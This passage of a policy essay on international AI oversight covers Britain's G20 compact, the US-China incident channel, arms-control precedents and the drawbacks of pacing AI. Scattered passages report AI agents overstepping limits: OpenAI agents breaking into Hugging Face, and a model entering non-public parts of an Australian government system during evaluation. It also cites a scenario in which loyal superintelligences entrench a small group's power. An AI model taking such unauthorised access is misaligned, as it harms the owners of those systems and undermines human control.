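Britain has chosen a smaller forum. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the country would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a global agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, described this as a pitch for Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November Burnham gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims, which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

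- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. The government is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help those that have no testers of their own.

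The second and third aims would help countries find out what developers are doing, and verification depends on that. None of the four aims limits how fast anyone develops AI, so the compact as announced would leave most of the competitive pressure in place. The G20 has no inspectors and cannot pass binding rules, but its meetings bring together both leading powers and 19 other members, including Japan and South Korea. Taiwan is absent, and the Netherlands takes part only through the European Union or as a guest.

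Britain has some experience as a broker. In 2023 it persuaded the United States and China to sign a joint declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park, although the declaration was not binding. Chinese officials may also doubt the neutrality of a close American ally that is home to Google DeepMind's headquarters. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that, for now, Britain is putting the international effort ahead of a dedicated AI law of its own, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. If Britain legislated first, companies based there would face limits that their rivals abroad did not. But it could then show other governments that the rules it proposed had worked at home.

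### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have moved faster on AI in direct talks than through any larger forum. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that officials discussed AI within the two countries' regular trade talks for the first time in September 2026. Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two sides announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

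The United States and China could not agree on a name for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote of "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government wrote of AI. In the same round of announcements, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

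The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the incident channel would let the US and Chinese governments quickly warn each other of serious incidents involving their own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they had to report or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who compared the channel to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow and warned that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

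A government cannot warn another about an accident until the company involved understands what has happened. OpenAI took at least a week to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, the White House could hardly have warned Beijing in time. Each government also has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting an accident could reveal how capable its newest models are.

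The commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for the November AI talks between China and the United States. It said the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one. The commentary also called for more countries to have a say. It quoted a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September, so the specifics would have to wait until November.

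It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's column in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still listed the exchange as due that month. Abiri thought the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent had also put pre-release checks on the American agenda, so the two sides may be able to make progress on this.

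Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

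How much further the understanding goes depends on its wording. A rule covering every military decision would reach a drone choosing a target, whereas a rule about launching major operations might not. A rule requiring human involvement could, in some sense, be met by a person who approves hundreds of targets an hour. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

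If both sides keep to it, the understanding could make an accidental war less likely, but it does not slow AI development. Bessent said in the same interview that American developers had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the United States had tightened its chip controls that same week. The incident channel may ease the security dilemma a little by making accidents easier to recognise, but it too gives developers no reason to slow down.

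These arrangements could still be a start. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. If officials agree on what counts as a loss of control, they will also have done some of the drafting for a treaty to limit that risk.

### Two powers first, or everyone?

Cold War arms control offers examples of both approaches. Talks on banning nuclear tests had dragged on for five years when American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963. They finished a treaty in less than two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. More than 100 other countries later joined.

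The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not end the nuclear arms race. The superpowers moved their tests underground and kept building weapons. France and China refused to join, and China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964. An AI agreement between two governments could go wrong in similar ways. The governments might limit only what is easy to check while the work that worries people moves elsewhere, or another country might carry on without them.

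The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests shows the danger of waiting for everyone to agree. India blocked it at the negotiating conference in Geneva, which worked by consensus, and the treaty's supporters got it adopted only by taking it to the General Assembly. It cannot take effect until 44 specific countries ratify it, so any one of them can block it, and after 30 years it is still not in force.

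The two leading powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, did the hardest bargaining over the Non-Proliferation Treaty themselves, and the UN helped them turn their bargain into a treaty for almost everyone. In August 1967 the two powers presented identical drafts to a committee of other countries. Those countries won changes, including a stronger commitment to negotiate on disarmament, and in June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the result by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

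AI is quite well suited to starting with an agreement between the United States and China, because no limit would achieve much unless both accepted it. They could agree on definitions, exchange lists of large data centres, and then let inspectors confirm small matching reductions. Two governments could take these steps faster than the UN's 193 members, and each could withdraw if the other cheated. A bilateral agreement would also suit an American government that refuses to answer to the UN.

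But other countries are exposed from the first day. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. The new incident channel runs between Washington and Beijing, so it would not oblige either of them to warn Australia. Extending the warnings to every affected country would burden the two powers very little and would not require them to share control over the limit.

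The two governments might also never conclude the wider agreement, because once they had a bargain that suited them, they would have little reason to let anyone else change it. Other countries could guard against this by asking for terms in the first text that let them join later, and by offering something in return. The obvious thing to offer is neutral inspectors, since neither power is likely to trust the other's staff inside its data centres. An agency that began by supplying those inspectors could later sign an agreement with the UN, as the IAEA did, and take in new members without giving the General Assembly control over how fast anyone may develop AI.

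## Could international oversight make things worse?

An oversight body that only inspected data centres would do little harm if it failed. One that could hold developers back might do a lot of harm, and some of it could come before the body started work.

### A sprint before the limits

If a rule holds every developer to the same pace, whoever is ahead when it starts stays ahead. Fudenberg and Koh found that a lead built in secret outlasts its discovery, and a lead built openly just before a deadline should last for the same reason. In Gan's model, a six-month lead over two equally advanced rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from a third to about 44%. A government that announces limits for next year therefore gives developers a reason to hurry this year. The incentive is stronger if each developer's allowance depends on its present size, because expanding its research programme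 now also increases its later allowance.

Nuclear testing offers a precedent for a rush before restrictions begin. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. In the seven weeks before that date, the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada. There may have been a smaller rush in the chip industry. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, as new Dutch export rules approached, although the company attributed much of the rise to older orders.

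Nobody has shown that the 2026 calls for limits made AI developers speed up. Parekh (2026) reported in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has instead delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But Anthropic campaigns for limits, so its delay is weak evidence of how other developers have responded.

Negotiators can remove most of the incentive to sprint before the rules take effect. They can base allowances on a year that has already ended, or set one ceiling for everybody, so that a developer already above it has to wait while its rivals catch up. They can also freeze the largest training runs while they settle the details. The risk of a sprint is therefore mainly an objection to rules with a long notice period.

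### Stored-up compute

Companies can keep buying chips under a limit on research. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. If labs paused capability research for a year at the start of the dangerous period and then returned to full speed, the remaining work would take about 11 months instead of 18, by Gan's formula. The year's pause would delay the finish by only about five months, and the most dangerous changes would come closer together.

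*Press Play To Continue*, Leicht's March 2026 essay against pausing AI, argues that there is little stored-up compute today. Developers have made their breakthroughs about as soon as chips made them feasible, so each further jump has had to wait for more hardware. A long pause would let compute build up, and later jumps would no longer have to wait.

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 ended in a sudden jump in testing. The Soviet Union resumed tests on 1 September 1961 and exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the most powerful bomb ever tested. It must have been preparing while diplomats were still negotiating. Even so, the moratorium had kept the three countries that had nuclear weapons in 1958 from testing for almost three years.

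A faster finish is not necessarily more dangerous, because safety researchers in the example have a total of 23 months to reduce the danger instead of 18. Governments could also lift the limit in stages or restrict the supply of chips. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would stop data centre construction. This would keep American compute from piling up but would also leave less of it for customers.

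Staged release works only if the agreement lasts long enough to reach the stages. If it collapsed first, the stored compute would still exist, as it would under any agreement that leaves the chips in place.

### Protection for the leading firms

The 2026 calls for pacing came from companies that were already ahead, and several critics think the rules would keep them there. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls Amodei's plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and expects the company to revise them whenever they hinder it. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. The plan would have governments require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so its rivals would bear most of the new cost.

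Fudenberg and Koh name the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) defends open models as critical for security, innovation and competition. Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Horowitz's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had earlier accused big technology companies of using forums in Congress to seek a licensing system that would largely cut out competitors. Andreessen Horowitz backs AI start-ups, so it has a commercial interest too, but its criticism may still be right.

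David Sacks, the Trump adviser, objects on other grounds, saying in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the two companies to slow down without asking for anything in return.

One reply is that delay hurts the leaders most. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted by Willison (2026) in June, pointed out that labs recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Every week that officials hold back a release shortens that period. But this applies only to delays in releasing a finished model. If a rule slows the building of the next generation, today's best model stays the best for longer, and its owner can keep charging high prices. The critics' case is therefore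 stronger against pacing development than against safety tests.

Competition also conflicts with safety. In Gan's model, going from three racing labs to two cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while adding a fourth raises it to 81%. A rule that drove out a competitor might make the race safer but leave customers worse off.

A good rule could limit the favouritism by exempting small developers until they came near the frontier, and by setting a single ceiling that would let followers catch up with the leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, complained in a comment on the essay *AI regulation is unsafe* that people who want rules to prevent extinction already know how often regulation stifles progress or is captured by industry. But they may know this and still be unable to prevent it.

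Open models are hard to regulate without reducing competition. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, so a serious limit on dangerous capabilities would have to forbid some open releases. Customers would then lose their cheapest alternative to the leading companies, even if the rest of the rule were well written.

### Power in too few hands

To enforce a limit on AI development, an international body would have to know where the world's large data centres are and be able to stop work in them. A government that controlled the body could use these powers to hold back a rival's economy, spare its own companies or steal secrets. Iraq complained for years that the UN inspectors looking for its banned weapons were spying for the United States. In January 1999 American officials told The New York Times that American spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams. The inspectors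 had left Iraq the month before, and their commission never returned.

Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, fear a similar problem within one country. They argue that the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would ration progress through politics rather than provide time for safety. A company's right to expand could come to depend on its political connections.

The worst case would be a small group in charge of an artificial superintelligence (ASI). Pethokoukis (2026) recalls an ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, in which a committee of American officials and company leaders controls such a system. The scenario raises the possibility that the committee "could rely on fully loyal ASIs to maintain their power". This is a story rather than evidence. Unrestrained competition can also concentrate power, as it does in the scenario,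 where the committee gains control during a race with China.

An inspectorate with no advanced AI of its own would be much less dangerous than an international project with the only superintelligence. Leicht thinks it is fortunate that several private companies now lead, because they have to compete for staff and customers. A single joint project would remove the check that this competition provides, but inspection could leave it in place.

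Even an inspectorate needs some power over developers. To prevent abuse of that power, its founders could require both the United States and China to approve any order to stop work, but either country could then protect its own companies, as with the veto in the UN Security Council. Each safeguard against abuse gives violators another way to escape enforcement, and better drafting can reduce this trade-off but can't remove it.

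### False reassurance

A government that has joined an international AI body can tell voters it has dealt with the problem. If the body is weak, joining it may use up the political will needed for a stronger measure. The Biological Weapons Convention looked like a working ban while the Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme. Britain has put its international effort first, so a vague agreement could delay binding rules at home.

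Karpf has the same worry about evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If people who have invested in the company pay evaluators that much, the evaluators are hardly independent, and if they earn a fifth of it, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Supervisors inside banks are different because they are there by law and the government can impose large fines.

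METR's first report from Anthropic counts somewhat against Karpf's objection because it was hardly comforting, although the company removed much of the supporting evidence. The objection is strongest against voluntary arrangements, and an official body could answer much of it with public funding and a legal right of entry.

A limit can also be too weak to matter. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would wait after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Parekh reports that the wait is 14 days, compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh, so investors evidently did not expect the promise to cost much.

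Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, then changed the 50 to 85 after the new announcement. His example assumes six more generations of models once recursive self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each one adds up to 12 weeks, and waiting 60 to 90 days adds up to 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases because researchers could keep working with older models.

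Amodei called the 14 days a first small step, and weak beginnings sometimes lead to stronger rules. After inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA's members in 1997 approved a model agreement that gave inspectors wider access. But they acted only after an obvious failure. An AI body could guard against false reassurance by regularly publishing a list of what it had been unable to check.

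### Later cures and slower growth

Amodei wants to slow AI development, but he also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, people will die because of the delay, although nobody will be able to identify which deaths it caused.

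Drug regulation has saved lives, but it has also led to deaths by delaying useful medicines. In the early 1960s an American official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, most of them in other countries. But after Congress tightened the rules in 1962, some new medicines, including heart drugs, reached patients in Britain years before they reached patients in the United States.

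Whether a delay is worthwhile depends first on the size of the danger. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, roughly a third of all deaths. A catastrophe that killed all 8.3 billion people would then kill about 415 times as many people as would die from a year's delay. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.24 percentage points. It would have to remove only about a fortieth of a 10% danger, but if the danger were 0.1%, a year's delay could not be worthwhile by this measure. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people instead of everyone, the delay would have to lower its chance by 20 percentage points. People who also count future generations would accept a year's delay for a smaller reduction in the risk of extinction.

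The answer also depends on what researchers do with the time gained by slowing down. In Gan's model, even labs acting together would not want to slow down if researchers learned nothing about safety. Amodei's estimate that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk is an untested judgement. An agreement that slowed capability research without requiring any safety research would depend heavily on that estimate being right.

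Slower research does not have to keep people from using existing AI. Under Gan's common rule with a 12-month limit on delay, labs use about 87% of their compute to serve customers, up from 45%. Hospitals and scientists would get more use out of current models while they waited for better ones.

Any oversight that works would delay some cures, because its purpose is to slow AI progress. It would also reduce competition from open models somewhat and concentrate some power. Long notice periods, favours for large companies and weak inspections are design faults that better rules could avoid.

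### What could work without an international body?

Sacks wants to discipline AI companies through product liability rather than an approval system. According to Karpf, Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the agency could enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends leaving new technologies to judges, who can adapt general principles case by case. It argues that forecasts of technology are unreliable and that early legislation leads to biased enforcement and capture by industry.

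Courts are suited to accidents that are fairly common and small enough for a company to pay for. In the two-lab game, damages would have to exceed about twice the prize to make a lab careful, and a lab that has just lost the prize may have nothing to pay with. After an irreversible catastrophe, there might be no court to award damages. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules extend strict liability to software, so injured people will not have to prove negligence. But only individuals can claim, and the rules mainly cover products on the market. They would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack came from an internal test.

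National licensing can prevent harm instead of compensating for it afterward. Amodei's second essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to improve AI, and a broader duty to pace frontier AI development. One legislature could pass it without waiting for a treaty, and it would bind every company in the country.

Leicht warns that a national limit can backfire if it goes too far. Politicians who wanted a quick victory might pass a domestic ban and leave an international treaty for later, and chips, money and researchers would move to other countries. Leicht would start with transparency and protection for whistleblowers, build a closely supervised market for independent assessment, and add targeted rules where the assessors found gaps. That plan avoids most harms of a badly designed pause, but it may be too slow if AI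 is already speeding up AI research.

Companies could also cooperate with one another. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance under which officials weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against any harm to competition. But the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that the regular meetings planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns. Gan thinks the law should distinguish agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim an exemption would be harmless.

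| Remedy | What it does to the reasons for hurrying | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Makes a developer bear more of the harm it causes | Disasters too large to pay for |
| National licensing | Removes the fear of domestic rivals | Rivals abroad keep going |
| Shared safety standards | Little, though each developer's work may be safer | No limit on speed |
| Publishing all research | Removes the advantage of being ahead | Secret and foreign research |

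### If everyone published everything

The last remedy in the table, publishing every finding at once, is the only one that slows labs as much as a common rule does in Gan's model, because no lab can get ahead of the others. It goes much further than releasing open models, because a company can publish a model's weights and still keep secret how it trained the model or what it is building next.

Gan gives three reasons why publication would fall short in practice. The first is delay. A lab that published everything three months late would have a three-month head start, which in the model raises its chance of beating two otherwise equal rivals from a third to about 39%. Second, labs would keep some research private. Third, foreign competitors could read whatever American labs published. Keeping the findings within one country would require access controls, which would be hard to maintain once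 several companies' entire research staffs had access.

China could publish too, but the two governments would then need an agreement and a way to check that neither country's labs were withholding findings.
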